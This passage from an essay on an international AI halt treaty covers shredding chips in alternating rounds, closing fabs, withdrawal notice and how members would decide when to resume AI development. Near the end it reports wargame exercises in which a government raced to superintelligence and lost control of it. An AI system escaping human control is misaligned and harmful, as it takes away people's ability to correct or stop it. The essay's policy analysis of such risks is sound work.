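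If each installment is a fifth of a country's remaining chips, the American advantage stays between 5.6 to one and 8.8 to one, whichever country goes first. After ten rounds, each country has 11 percent of its original chips. Each side would want to verify a round before starting the next, and neither could gain much of an advantage by stopping halfway.

If the fabs keep running while crews shred the chips, they will replace the chips being destroyed. If states demolish the fabs first, a country that then stops shredding keeps its remaining chips while the others cannot replace theirs. It would be safer to close the fabs but maintain them, shred the chips in alternating rounds, and demolish the fabs and lithography machines last. A country that was cheated halfway could then have new chips in five to seven months, provided that the fabs were on its own or friendly territory. Most American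 AI chips are made in Taiwan, so China could not rely on this protection unless its own fabs improved.

### Leaving and resuming

None of the earlier treaties Finke reviews specifies conditions for declaring its purpose achieved. Their exit terms mainly cover how a state may leave early. START required six months' notice, New START three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve months and keeps a state bound if it is at war when the notice runs out. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, which is shorter than the notice in about 70% of the 86 agreements in one study.

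The notice period before withdrawal provides nearly all the warning if chips stay in working data centers, but four months of notice adds little if a state needs two years or more to rebuild. In that case, negotiators could make it easier to leave. This might help persuade governments to join, since Finke expects states that feel trapped to violate an agreement more readily. However, a right to leave is worth less to a government that has destroyed what it would need after leaving.

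Finke would have the agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and if the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Destroying fabs and toolmakers doesn't suit such a short agreement, because members could vote to resume and then wait longer for chips than the agreement had lasted. A fixed end date also lets companies prepare. If they could order lithography machines and train staff in year four, much of the rebuild time would pass before the agreement ended.

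The members also have to decide when AI is safe enough to resume. Finke considers asking a council of experts, but states may weigh unemployment, misuse and extinction differently, and companies would work hard to meet the literal terms of any test. Even if a halt were stable, Lifland would want superintelligence eventually, probably within 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects would remain dangerous. If researchers solved the safety problem in year six, having no fabs would delay whatever benefits AI could bring.

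Some supporters of a halt would accept that delay. In the AI Futures Project discussion, the commenter who wanted to reduce fab capacity suggested ending Plan S by restarting with far fewer chips. By the rule of thumb above, an intelligence explosion with a tenth of the chips would be five times slower. That would give people more time to notice mistakes, and it wouldn't depend on regulators stopping companies from using chips they owned.

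Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that deals could last for decades. His team ran about ten exercises that began with American and Chinese leaders already wanting a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average than the others. In one of the failures, governments sharply restricted the computing capacity used for AI development without checking what it was used for. Few people could work with the AI systems, so safety research made little progress. After a few years, a new administration lifted the limits, raced to superintelligence and lost control of it. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening roughly twice. If the players had shredded the chips and closed the fabs, the new administration would have had to wait for hardware, but the safety research would have been no further along.
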